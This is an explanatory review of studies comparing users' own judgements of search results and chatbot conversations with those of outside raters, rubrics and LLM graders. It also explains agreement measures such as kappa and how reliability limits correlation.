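# Do rubrics, outside raters and automated graders track the preferences of the people who had the conversation?

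## What is being compared, and how agreement is measured

Developers of AI assistants usually judge the quality of answers by scoring conversations. A grader reads an exchange and gives it a number, or picks the better of two answers. Developers compare versions of an assistant by these scores and train new versions to score higher. The scores usually come from a paid worker who reads the exchange afterwards, a list of criteria written by an expert, or a second language model (the kind of text-producing program that runs the assistant), rather than from the person who asked the question. Papers and company announcements often call the results "human preferences". Researchers have measured how well these scores match the preferences of the person who had the conversation in web search, in user studies and on the logs of deployed assistants.

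### Who judges, and what they know

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a short reply to her landlord, who wants to inspect the flat on Thursday. The assistant writes a polite 120-word message that declines Thursday, cites the tenant's right to notice and suggests the following week.

The tenant is the *user*, the person who asked the question or held the conversation (studies of web search call them the query owner). She knows that her lease comes up for renewal next month, that she and the landlord normally exchange two-line texts, and that she objected to the hour, not the day. By the weekend she will also know how he reacted to the message. A *first-party judgement* is the user's rating of her own conversation, or her choice between two answers to her own request.

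An *outside rater* judges a conversation without having taken part in it. Outside raters include crowd workers, trained annotators and subject experts, and they work from the transcript. A rater may well count the legal citation as a strength, since the transcript doesn't mention the renewal. An outside rater can also know more than the user. A housing lawyer would notice if the message gave the wrong notice period, which the tenant might miss.

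A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points, that a person or model uses to score a response. One for this request might ask whether the message is polite, stays under 80 words and proposes another time. A rubric includes only the criteria its writer thought of in advance. An *automated grader* is a language model that a developer has prompted to score or compare responses, with or without a rubric. It receives the same transcript as the outside rater, plus anything the developer adds to the prompt. A *reward model*, by contrast, is a model that developers train on preference or feedback data to score responses. They then use its scores to train the assistant.

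*Authors Should Annotate* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders could infer what users of a commercial chatbot were thinking. During their chats, users answered multiple-choice questions about their feelings or motives, such as why they wanted to make a blanket. Outsiders then read the conversations and guessed the answers to 1,962 of these questions from 327 users. Crowd workers matched the user's answer 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. Experts (on a sample of 300) and language models each matched about 42 to 43%. The questions concerned users' states of mind, not the quality of the chatbot's answers. The company also paid users for each response, and some of the researchers work there. Even so, the gap between the users' answers and the outsiders' guesses is large, given that the outsiders had read the conversations.

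Some studies try to bring outside ratings closer to the user's own by asking annotators to take the user's perspective. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) told its outside annotators to assess each dialogue as if they were the user, and *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had annotators choose which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. The resulting labels are predictions of the user's preference. In the second study, two annotators making the same comparison agreed in only 47% of ratings, with "about the same" as a permitted answer.

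### What "preference" can refer to

The tenant can report more than one preference. Directly after reading the draft, she might give it four stars out of five. She might choose the better of two drafts shown side by side, which is called a *pairwise preference*. Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers to their request, reported more than 82 million votes in June 2026, by its own count. She might press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but most such buttons are optional, so the people who press them may differ from those who don't. She might also type "shorter, please", copy the text or close the window. Researchers treat this kind of behaviour as *implicit feedback*, a sign of whether the user is satisfied. These signs are ambiguous, because a user who leaves may have what she needed or may have given up. Finally, she might reconsider the draft a week later, when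 the landlord has either moved the inspection or taken offence.

A person's ratings and pairwise choices do not always agree. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course rate responses singly from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the same responses in pairs. The choice implied by a person's two ratings matched their actual choice in 60% of cases. Most mismatches involved "no preference" on one side; outright reversals made up about 12%. The annotators were outsiders to the conversations, so the experiment does not measure users' preferences, but it shows that the form of the question changes the preference recorded. A grader that predicts star ratings well may therefore predict choices less well, even for the same people.

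### Why outsiders became the norm

Before language models, researchers evaluated spoken dialogue systems by inviting people into a laboratory, giving them a task and asking them to fill in a questionnaire. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes how that work moved to crowdsourcing sites, where workers may talk to the system and rate the conversation, or may only rate a response in a context taken from elsewhere. Researchers also ran field trials with real callers, including one with bus timetable enquiries in Pittsburgh. The survey's main reason for wanting fewer people involved is that user studies take careful preparation and participants must be recruited and paid. A stored transcript is easier to work with because several raters can score it and can score it again later.

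Training gave researchers a further reason to hire outside raters, because few customers would probably rank as many as nine versions of every answer they asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its versions of GPT-3 that follow instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labellers, through Upwork and Scale AI. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained InstructGPT to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

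Labellers had instructions to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers "are not the users who generated the prompts", so the intention they inferred may differ from the real one. Labellers also could not see the setting in which a customer would use the answer.

The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" describes the groups that influenced the training. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers' prompts determined what the training data was about, but these customers were not representative of all users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's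 networks. A customer building a product may also want things that the product's end users do not.

The paper's best-known result is that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, which is good evidence that the result did not depend on one small team. It does not show whether these outside raters agreed with the people who had the conversations. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost.

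### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. A figure of 73% is hard to interpret alone because two judges will often agree by luck. For example, if an outside rater guesses whether the user reported being satisfied in each of 100 conversations, some of the guesses will probably be right by chance.

| | Rater: satisfied | Rater: dissatisfied | Total |
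|---|---|---|---|
| User: satisfied | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| User: dissatisfied | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 68 + 8 = 76 conversations, or 76%. But each says "satisfied" 80% of the time. If the rater had handed out those 80 verdicts at random, both would say "satisfied" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both "dissatisfied" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

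κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the table, where kappa is 0.25, the rater found 8 of the 20 dissatisfied users. A grader that marked every conversation "satisfied" would have a kappa of 0, even though its raw agreement would be 80%, higher than the rater's.

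The same raw agreement can correspond to a much higher kappa when verdicts are more evenly split. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, automated graders and human annotators agreed 76.3% of the time with ties excluded, nearly the same as in the table, but kappa was 0.525. If the InstructGPT labellers' choices also split about evenly, their 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. Satisfaction data tends to be lopsided because most conversations go well, so raw agreement overstates agreement beyond chance the most for this kind of data.

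For scores on a scale, researchers generally report a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two judges' scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

None of these measures shows whether one judge scores consistently higher or lower than another. A rater who always scores one point below the user correlates perfectly with the user but never gives the same score. *FindLink* (2026), which tests models on scientific reasoning, reports a correlation of 0.958 between human reviewers' and an automated grader's average scores for 12 systems, yet one system got 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the grader. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54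 automated graders for both correlation and agreement. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those 36 then passed a test based on kappa. Correlation also falls when scores cover a narrow range, even if the judges' scores are close on every item, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes about its own results. A low correlation among conversations that nearly everyone liked is therefore weak evidence of disagreement.

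### Single conversations and whole assistants

*Conversation-level agreement* is how closely two judges' scores match on single conversations. *System-level agreement* is how closely their rankings of whole assistants match, based on average scores. System-level agreement is usually higher, sometimes much higher, for reasons that may have nothing to do with how well a judge understands users.

In a simple model, each score is the sum of the assistant's general quality, on which user and rater agree completely, and effects particular to the conversation, on which they do not agree at all. If general quality accounts for 10% of the variation in each judge's scores, the correlation between user and rater is 0.10 over single conversations drawn from many assistants. Averaging 100 conversations per assistant leaves the variation due to quality at 0.10 but shrinks the particular variation from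 0.90 to 0.009, because most of it cancels. The correlation between the averages is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009), or about 0.92. Under these assumptions, averaging n conversations turns a single-conversation correlation of r into nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). The rater in this example ranks assistants very well but cannot tell which of any one assistant's conversations pleased their users.

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared ratings by participants (first-party evaluation) with ratings by outside raters (third-party evaluation). The correlation was 0.32 on single dialogues and 0.97 on each system's average scores. The 0.97 is a Pearson correlation; the Spearman rank correlation was only 0.61. When there are few systems, one very bad one can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the two groups rank the others differently.

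Averaging over many conversations cancels random differences between graders and users, but not systematic ones, such as a grader liking a style that users do not. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five automated graders re-judge 4,000 pairs of answers on which Arena users had already voted, each on their own request. Kappa with the users' votes was low for every grader, between 0.05 and 0.30, partly because the graders could declare ties but the sample left out users' ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. The two graders with the highest kappas, 0.27 and 0.30, still ranked the nine systems much as users did, each putting 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the users' order. A grader with a kappa of 0.20 put 30 pairs in that order, and the one with 0.05 put 21, where chance would give about 18.

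A low kappa can therefore accompany either an almost perfect ranking of systems or a nearly useless one. Adding data did not always help. For three of the graders, at least a quarter of the system comparisons tested never settled in agreement with the users at any available sample size. The kind of agreement that matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between two assistants needs system-level agreement, while someone searching logs for failed conversations needs agreement on single conversations. So does a developer who trains on scores for individual responses, such as those from a reward model.

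### The ceiling that reliability sets

*Reliability* is how far repeated or parallel ratings of the same thing agree. In the standard model of measurement a score is a stable part plus random error, and reliability is the stable part's share of the variation. Random error widens the spread of each judge's scores and adds nothing to what they have in common, so it pulls the correlation between them down:

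observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Because the underlying correlation cannot exceed 1, the highest correlation we can expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If users' ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and raters' have a reliability of 0.6, that ceiling is √0.30, or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.44 would then correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.8. The formula assumes that the two judges' errors are independent. If the same irrelevant factor, such as length, sways both judges, the observed correlation can be too high.

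The effect appears wherever several people label the same item. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five annotators label each conversation turn and compared an automated grader's labels with the winning label. The grader's agreement with that label depended heavily on how much the annotators agreed with each other. On a graded scale, it was 0.34 where only two of the five had chosen the winning label, 0.38 where three or four had, and 0.63 where all five had.

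Many papers use a simpler limit, the agreement between humans. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) treats the kappa of 0.724 between its experts as the proper ceiling for its grader, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for an automated scorer. Human agreement is a sensible benchmark, since it shows whether the grader does as well as one more person would, but it is too low to be a ceiling. The raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* correlated with one another at only 0.28 on one task, writing outreach messages. By the formula above, a grader with no random error that captured everything those raters had in common would correlate at √0.28, or 0.53, with any one of them, and at about 0.73 with the average of three. Graders do sometimes exceed human agreement in practice.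 In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the automated grader's kappa with crowd workers was 0.63, while the workers' kappa with each other was 0.56. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns against concluding from such a result that a grader outperforms people, because averaging the human scores removes much of their individual noise.

All these reliabilities are for outside raters. Users normally rate a conversation only once, so their reliability, the other number under the square root, is usually unknown. Their ratings also have other problems, such as being influenced by what they expected of the assistant. If a study reports a correlation of 0.3 between users and outsiders, the outsiders may have misread the users, or the users might have answered differently an hour later. Researchers can measure how much of the disagreement comes from users' inconsistency only by asking them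 twice.

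## Web search: people who typed the query against assessors who did not

Search companies faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. They usually evaluated a change to a search engine by sampling queries from the logs and paying assessors to judge the results. The assessors often knew little about the subject and could not ask why someone had typed the query. Search also allows a direct comparison, because researchers can show the same results to the person who typed the query and to a stranger.

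### Owners and strangers judging the same results

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, ran this experiment at Google. They could not trace the people behind logged queries, so they collected queries from paid assessors instead. Seven times over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of assessors in the United States to look through their own Google search history and submit one query they had typed for personal reasons. This gave them 23,530 queries with known owners.

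Over the following seven weeks, assessors saw pairs of result lists, ten results each, and either picked the list they would prefer if they had issued the query or stated no preference. Each query went to the person who had typed it and to five other assessors chosen at random. The screen did not show assessors which queries were their own.

In five of the six experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse, relying on the principle that Google's ordering is better, on average, than a rearranged one. An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list. These experiments therefore tested whether owners or strangers more reliably detected a known difference in quality.

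Owners had the higher average score in all five. The table gives the number of assessors Google would have needed to identify the better list with 95% confidence.

| How the worse list differed | Owners needed | Strangers needed | Significant gap in average score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 below the top result, instead of 12–20 | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Two of results 2–5 swapped with two of results 6–10 | 191 | 322 | Yes |
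| Results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | No |
| Result 21 inserted in fifth place among results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
| Results for the same query with its third word removed | 24 | 43 | Yes |

The gaps in average score were small, between 0.003 and 0.049. The largest equals about five in every hundred verdicts moving up one step, for example from "no preference" to the better list. Even a small increase in the average score can greatly reduce the number of assessors needed, because that number falls with the square of the score. If strangers average 0.10 and owners 0.14, with the same spread, about half as many owners are needed as strangers.

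Chouldechova and Mease do not break the results down by type of query. They found the largest gaps between owners and strangers when the worse list came from far down Google's ranking and when they removed a word from the query. The missing-word experiment used only queries of five or more words, such as "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty". In that experiment, strangers chose the wrong list more often than owners did, perhaps because only the owner knew whether "Mastercard" mattered. When the worse list came from far down the ranking, owners and strangers chose wrongly about equally often, but strangers more often had no preference.

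Owners had already seen Google's results for their queries, so part of their advantage could come from preferring Google's real top ten because it looked familiar. The comparison of results 12–20 with results 42–50 avoids this problem because neither list resembles what the owners originally saw. The significant gap between owners and strangers in that comparison is the best evidence that owners' knowledge helped. Familiarity also gave owners little advantage in the experiment that inserted results 11 and 12, where they and strangers scored almost the same.

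The sixth experiment compared two real versions of Google's search algorithm. Assessors who had not typed the queries disliked the change, while the people who had typed them were roughly neutral. Measurements from live traffic were also roughly neutral, so a company relying on the assessors might have rejected a harmless change. Google kept the details secret, and the paper acknowledges that this gives readers outside Google little reason to be convinced.

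The queries were also atypical, with about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's logs. Missing responses limited the analysis to between 39% and 55% of the queries in each experiment. Some owners judged searches they had made months earlier, which may have reduced their advantage.

### Choosing a grader by its match to searchers

Google's experiments support using the people who typed the queries as assessors, but these people are hard to recruit and some drop out. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, used a smaller supply of judgements from people who typed the queries to choose an automated grader, as Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*.

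Bing collected judgements from searchers at or near the time they needed the information, while they could see the whole results page. Most were employees and contractors doing their normal searches, and some were members of the public. Each searcher labelled at least two results as good, neutral or bad, and the record included a description of what they wanted. The team used these labels to build about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. A labeller, human or model, was accurate if it scored the preferred result higher.

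Bing's best crowd workers were 19% more accurate than its typical crowd workers, its employees were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate. Employees cost eight times as much as typical crowd workers, and GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much. Microsoft published only relative accuracy, not the share of searchers' preferences that each group matched. The searchers were also a particular group, and Microsoft staff reviewed the queries and pages in the collection. If reviewers removed preferences that looked mistaken, they may have removed some that only the searcher could have explained.

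The model had an advantage over crowd workers because the team had chosen its prompt for how well the resulting labels matched searchers' own, while crowd workers followed written guidelines and typically had little training. Some crowd workers misunderstood whole classes of query. For instance, an assessor who does not realise that someone typed a company's name to reach its website will undervalue that site. Others made careless mistakes or submitted junk. Employees nearly matched the model, which suggests that typical crowd workers' lack of training and care explains much of the model's lead over them.

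Thomas and colleagues also call web search "an easy case" in some ways, because the model had learned from web text and was judging web pages, and the queries required no private information. The test records included descriptions of what people wanted, and they expect lower accuracy on ordinary queries without such descriptions. The results describe a version of GPT-4 and Bing's workforce from that period. Developers have since released much stronger models, but the method of choosing a grader does not depend on which model is current.

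The method has four steps:

1. Collect judgements from people about results for their own requests, and set some aside.
2. Write many candidate prompts, possibly for several models, and have each one score the remaining results.
3. Choose the candidate whose scores best match the people's judgements.
4. Measure its match on the judgements set aside, then use it on everything else and keep checking samples.

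The public part of the study shows why it matters to test many prompts, since nobody could have told from reading them which would do best. It used a collection from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Assessors had written the search topics themselves and then judged 3,000 documents in the sample. They invented the information needs, but each was the authority on what the topic meant. The team tried 32 prompts made by switching five features on or off, and kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to score topic match and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to imitate five raters lowered kappa by 0.13. The team then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

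Holding out some judgements for testing matters because the best of many candidate prompts scores highest partly because of luck. With 400 preference pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, chance moves the measured accuracy by about four percentage points in either direction. If 42 prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear nearly five points more accurate than it was.

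Thomas and colleagues tested for this by splitting their documents in half 1,000 times, choosing a prompt on one half and measuring it on the other. The chosen feature combination beat the plainest prompt every time, and the chosen rewording beat the original wording 989 times. But they split the documents at random, so most topics probably appeared in both halves. The test shows that the choice holds for new documents on familiar topics, but it is weaker evidence that the choice holds for new topics or new people.

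Later studies found a weaker match with searchers' own judgements of usefulness. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) adapted Bing's prompt style and tested six models on pages that participants in two search datasets had opened and rated. No model's overall correlation with the participants' ratings exceeded 0.38. A follow-up, *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), reached a correlation of 0.53 on a dataset with 25 searchers, compared with 0.35 for outside annotators. That was the best result from 20 combinations of model and prompt, and the models also received the searcher's clicks, reading times and satisfaction ratings. Kappa was nearly the same for the best model (0.19) and the annotators (0.17), so the model was better at ordering pages than at reproducing the searcher's labels.

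Models and people can also make the same mistake. Chouldechova and Mease cite research in which assessors without subject expertise paid too much attention to whether a page contained the query's words. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments in which adding those words to irrelevant documents raised the scores that models gave them. First-party judgements can expose this mistake if they cover irrelevant pages that contain the query's words.

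### Guessing someone else's taste in films

Taste in films is more personal than relevance to a query, which is partly a matter of fact. *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outsiders could judge another person's taste. Sixteen users each rated 15 films they had watched and wrote a sentence about each. Six recommendation programs then suggested more films, which the users also rated from 1 to 5. For each user, three assessors from a group of 19 read the earlier ratings and comments and guessed the new ratings.

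Single assessors matched the user's rating exactly 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time. The spread of users' ratings suggests that this accuracy is not high, although the paper describes it that way. An assessor who always answered 4 would have matched exactly 31.4% of the time, and one who always answered 3 would have come within one point 76.2% of the time. When the researchers reduced the ratings to like and dislike, assessors were right 62.1% of the time, against about 50% by chance (a kappa of about 0.24). Assessors tended to guess too high and had more trouble with films the user disliked.

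The assessors did learn something about the users. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' ratings and 0.42 with one another's guesses. By the reliability formula, averaging the guesses of any number of such assessors would raise the correlation with the user's ratings only to about 0.55. It would still fall short of 1 because the assessors could not learn everything about the user from the earlier ratings and comments, and because the user's own ratings may be inconsistent.

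Assessors did much better at ranking the recommendation programs. Kendall's tau between rankings based on their guesses and rankings based on users' ratings was roughly 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the test. These values are imprecise because there were at most six programs to rank.

In search too, individual judgements agree less than rankings of whole systems do. Lu and colleagues report that in a TREC study by Ellen Voorhees, the topic's author and other assessors agreed on only 40% to 50% of the documents that either had called relevant. Yet changing assessors barely altered the ranking of search systems, with a tau of 0.94, according to Thomas and colleagues. Their GPT-4 labels ranked 110 system entries much as the TREC assessors' labels did, with a tau of 0.77 to 0.86. When the labels were used to rank queries by how badly a system handled them, tau was only 0.42 to 0.44.

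How reliably model labels rank search systems also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, found that models overrated the relevance of documents. Their labels were adequate for comparing systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but not on measures that only count relevant documents among the first ten.

### From a results page to a conversation

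The owner's advantage probably carries over to conversations, since users of an assistant also know things that they do not type, but its size may differ. A search result has a narrow purpose, and an assessor can often tell whether a page would help someone who typed a given query. The tenant's message is harder for an outsider to judge because it also has to suit her relationship with her landlord. But a conversation tells an outsider more than a short query does, because the user may explain the problem, correct the assistant or reject an answer.

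Google's experiments used results that were the same for everyone. Chouldechova and Mease predicted that tailoring results to a person's location, search history and social connections would widen the gap between searchers and outside assessors, perhaps until the assessors' judgements became useless for many experiments. They did not test this, but outside raters face the same difficulty when they judge an assistant that uses a person's earlier conversations.

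Conversations also have multiple turns, and the user's next message depends on what the assistant wrote. A searcher can compare two lists of results for one query, but conversations with two assistants diverge after the first answer, so a choice between two first answers does not show which conversation would have ended better.

*On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) describes a Google study by Huffman and Hochster in which people worked on search tasks until they had finished, then rated their satisfaction. For all but 14 points in the study's plot, there was another session with more relevant results for its first query but lower satisfaction. The relevance of the first query's results therefore did not reliably identify which sessions satisfied people, though more relevant results may still have produced more satisfaction on average.

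Search labels are also easier to reuse, because a searcher's judgement of a page for a query can help score any search engine that returns the page. A new assistant writes new answers that no user has judged. Users' judgements of old answers can still help developers choose a grader, and automated graders have outdone crowd workers on chatbot dialogues as well. But the new answers may be in styles missing from the set used to choose the grader, so developers need fresh judgements from users whenever the assistant changes.

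## Users and outside raters scoring the same conversation

In several studies of conversational systems, users scored their own conversations, and outsiders then scored the recordings or transcripts. Early studies used telephone systems, and later ones used voice assistants, social chatbots and large language models. The correlations between users' and outsiders' scores range from 0.14 to 0.76, even though the researchers asked nearly the same question. Much of the variation comes from what people scored and how consistently the outsiders scored it.

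### Telephone calls about bus times

Let's Go was a telephone service that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) analysed 128 calls that 38 people made to the service in a laboratory study. The callers scored each exchange with the system from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Advanced students of computer science and engineering, whom the paper calls experts, then listened to the recordings and scored the same 2,897 exchanges, trying to take the caller's point of view.

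The median of the experts' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5 with the callers' scores. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close but not equal, so a 4 paired with a 5 counts as three quarters of an agreement.

These calls suited outside raters because every caller wanted bus information and an expert could hear when the system misunderstood a request or repeated a question. The scoring method may also have raised the correlation. Users and experts both gave a running score, and every call started at 5 because nothing had gone wrong yet. If two people start at 5 and lower their scores as errors accumulate, their scores will correlate even if they disagree about how annoying each error was. A call averaged about 23 exchanges, and most scores were probably close to the one before, so the 2,897 exchanges provide much less evidence than 2,897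 independent ratings would.

Ultes and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally use expert ratings instead of user ratings, because scoring every exchange makes a call longer and annoys the caller. They also noted that software predicted the experts' scores better than the callers'. Their most accurate program used logged details, such as the speech recogniser's confidence score and how often the system repeated a prompt. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the experts' scores and at 0.61 with the callers' scores when they trained it separately on each set.

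This second argument is weak because the experts followed strict guidelines, so they may have reacted to the same countable events that the software logged. Callers may have also reacted to other things, or scored less consistently, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers also trained programs on the experts' scores and tested them on the callers'. Averaged over the five score levels, the most accurate kind of program predicted the caller's score 34% of the time, compared with 50% when it was trained on callers' scores and 20% by chance. But its predictions correlated with the callers' scores about equally well either way (0.59 and 0.61). A program trained on the experts' scores could therefore tell roughly which moments were better or worse for callers, but couldn't reliably predict the exact score a caller would give.

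### Single responses and whole interactions

In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested two ways of scoring the company's voice assistant, Alexa. Eight users tried to achieve 30 goals that the researchers had set. For 15 goals, the users scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. For the other 15, they scored the interaction so far, much as the Let's Go callers had done. Outside annotators then listened to the audio and scored the same exchanges by the same two methods.

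The annotators' scores correlated with users' scores at 0.76 for single responses, but at only 0.36 for the interaction so far. The annotators' agreement with one another fell further, from 0.94 to 0.26. For the interaction so far, a later version of the paper, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), gives 0.32 for the correlation with users and 0.20 for the agreement among annotators.

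Annotators could easily judge a single response because the scale referred to things they could hear. A 1 meant Alexa had failed to understand the request, and a 5 meant it had met the request completely and efficiently. If the user then repeated or reworded the request, annotators could also tell that the response had probably failed.

To score the interaction so far, an annotator had to decide where it began. Someone might ask for music, then cancel an appointment, then check the weather. If the music request went badly, the user might still be irritated during the second request, but an annotator who treated the second request as a new interaction would ignore the first. The annotators marked where they thought each new interaction began, and kappa for these marks was only 0.16. This ambiguity helps explain why running scores matched users much better on Let's Go, where callers stuck to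 one subject.

The users also seem to have found running scores difficult. The researchers excluded exchanges whose running scores the users were unsure about, which left 700, compared with 950 for single responses. Without this exclusion, the gap between the two methods might have been wider. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only eight users and their goals differed between the methods. But the annotators' agreement with each other fell so sharply that the difference in goals is unlikely to explain the drop.

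Longer conversations also give raters more to disagree about. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, raters gave a single score to a conversation of about 20 messages, and the researchers suspect that different raters based it on different messages. The user may have based their score on a different message again. For example, a user who liked four drafts of a message and hated the fifth could reasonably give the conversation any score from 2 to 4.

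Raters who discuss their scores until they agree with each other can still disagree with the user. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 users at a Chinese university brought their own questions to 25 people who acted as search assistants and looked up the answers. Outside annotators scored single turns and whole sessions, and had to discuss and revise their scores until they reached a consensus. Chu and colleagues found some consistency between these scores and the users' own, but also "considerable differences". They also cite an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues in which users and crowd workers agreed only weakly about search conversations, although their scores followed similar patterns.

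### Chat without a task

Agreement can also be low when a conversation has no task to complete, because a rater then has to guess whether the user enjoyed it. Researchers still relied mostly on outside raters to judge such conversations. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) reviewed 20 papers on open-ended chat systems, mostly from leading venues and all published since 2018. In 16 of them, people scored responses to dialogues they had taken no part in. Only two had the same person talk to the system and judge it.

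Finch and Choi compared users' scores with an outside rater's on 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university competition to build chatbots that the public can talk to through Alexa. Users had scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers took 20 at each score. One of the two researchers, who had more than three years' experience in the field, then scored all 100.

Kappa between the expert's and users' scores was 0.13, which means that the expert and the user gave the same score to about 30 of the 100 conversations. Chance alone would have produced about 20 matches, because users' scores were evenly spread. When the researchers divided the scores into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), kappa rose only to 0.22.

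The expert scored more harshly, averaging 2.4 to the users' 3.0 and giving a 5 to only three conversations, even though the conversations came from the researchers' own chatbot. But harshness explains only part of the disagreement. The totals imply that the expert gave low scores to about 28 of the 40 conversations that users had scored low and about 28 of the 60 that users had scored high. If the expert had differed only in having a higher standard, the 56 conversations the expert scored low would have included all 40 that users scored low, and kappa would have been about 0.69.

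One source of the disagreement may be the relevance of the chatbot's responses, which the expert also scored. Average relevance was 1.9 in conversations the expert gave an overall score of 1, and 4.3 in those the expert gave a 5. Grouped by the users' overall scores instead, average relevance ranged only from 2.2 to 3.3. An expert who can look back over a conversation may notice irrelevant replies that a user chatting aloud for fun may overlook. However, the study had only one expert and one chatbot, and Finch and Choi call their findings preliminary.

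### Role-played conversations with four chatbots

Svikhnushina and Pu used many more conversations, with three outside ratings for each. Their 1,920 dialogues came from an earlier study of four pre-ChatGPT chatbots designed to show empathy. Researchers gave participants an emotion and a short description of a situation, half of them positive and half negative, to act out in a six-turn conversation with each chatbot. Participants then scored the chatbot on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense, and rated the conversation overall on a three-point scale. They count as users because they had the conversations, although they didn't have the feelings they described.

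In October 2023, crowd workers in the United States answered the same questions about the transcripts. Svikhnushina and Pu accepted only experienced workers with a 98% approval rate, and still rejected a quarter of the work as too hasty or contradictory. Even after this screening, the workers agreed with each other at a level close to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows for more than two raters, was 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for the overall rating.

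The users' ratings showed three effects:

- The chatbots differed in quality.
- Ratings differed between positive and negative situations.
- The differences between chatbots depended on whether the situation was positive or negative.

The crowd workers' ratings showed only that the chatbots differed, mainly because one stood out from the rest. A developer who relied on these ratings would have identified that chatbot, but would not have learned that the chatbots compared differently depending on whether the user had good or bad news.

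Random noise in the crowd workers' ratings probably explains only some of this. Noise makes every effect harder to detect, but the test statistic for differences between chatbots fell only to about a third, from 258 with users' ratings to 85 with crowd workers', while the statistic for positive against negative situations fell to about a fiftieth, from 43 to 0.9. The crowd workers seem to have rated conversations about positive and negative situations much the same. They may have missed something about how the chatbots handled bad news. Or acting out a sad situation may have changed the users' mood, and therefore their ratings, whatever the chatbot wrote.

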